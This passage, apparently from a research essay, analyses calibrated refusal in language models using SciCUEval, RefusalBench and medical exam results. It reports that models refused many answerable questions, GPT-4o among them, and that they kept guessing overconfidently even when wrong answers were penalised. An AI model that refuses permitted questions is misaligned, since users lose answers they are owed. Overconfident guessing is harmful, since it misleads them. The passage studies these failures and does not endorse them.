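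Some of this error may come from the marking. RefusalBench normally counts a refusal as correct only if it gives the right reason, so a model that rightly refused but gave the wrong reason would look overconfident. But errors were larger for answers (0.406 to 0.580) than for refusals (0.226 to 0.519), so this marking rule can't explain all of the error.

### How general is the weakness?

A general weakness in calibrated refusal can appear as needless refusals as well as too many answers. A model that answers 80% of the questions it should decline on one test and refuses 63% of the questions it should answer on another has made both errors. This variation between tests rules out a fixed answering bias, but it is also a sign of poor control over abstention. Several models also kept answering when penalties made answering a losing strategy, and their confidence was too high. Together, these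 findings suggest that the problem is much wider than SciCUEval's tables.

However, the tests give models different instructions, and a model should behave differently when its prompt asks for option labels only than when it lists refusal codes. GPT-4o could have had the same sensitivity on SciCUEval and RefusalBench, in which case the instructions would explain much of the difference between its scores. Models also separate answerable from unanswerable questions very well in some settings. The agents that Zhang and Li tested on single-cell data had a *d*′ of about 2.9 once they had an option to decline. The hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models also show that language models can avoid frequent guessing from memory.

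The second argument works well against a fixed habit of answering, but less well against a general weakness in calibrated refusal. A prompt can explain why a model declines more often, but not why GPT-4o refused most of the slightly damaged questions it should have answered. Unclear instructions also can't explain the medical exam results, because that prompt stated the penalty for a mistake and scored "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer.

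On balance, the evidence suggests that models released up to 2025 have a general weakness in adjusting how readily they answer based on the available evidence and the stakes. SciCUEval's scores are consistent with this but add little support, because the benchmark used one set of prompts, didn't record confidence and never varied the consequences of a mistake. It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 have the same weakness. Their scores on memory questions vary enormously between models, and there appear to be no published results that measure both their confidence and their abstention when a fact is missing from supplied scientific material.
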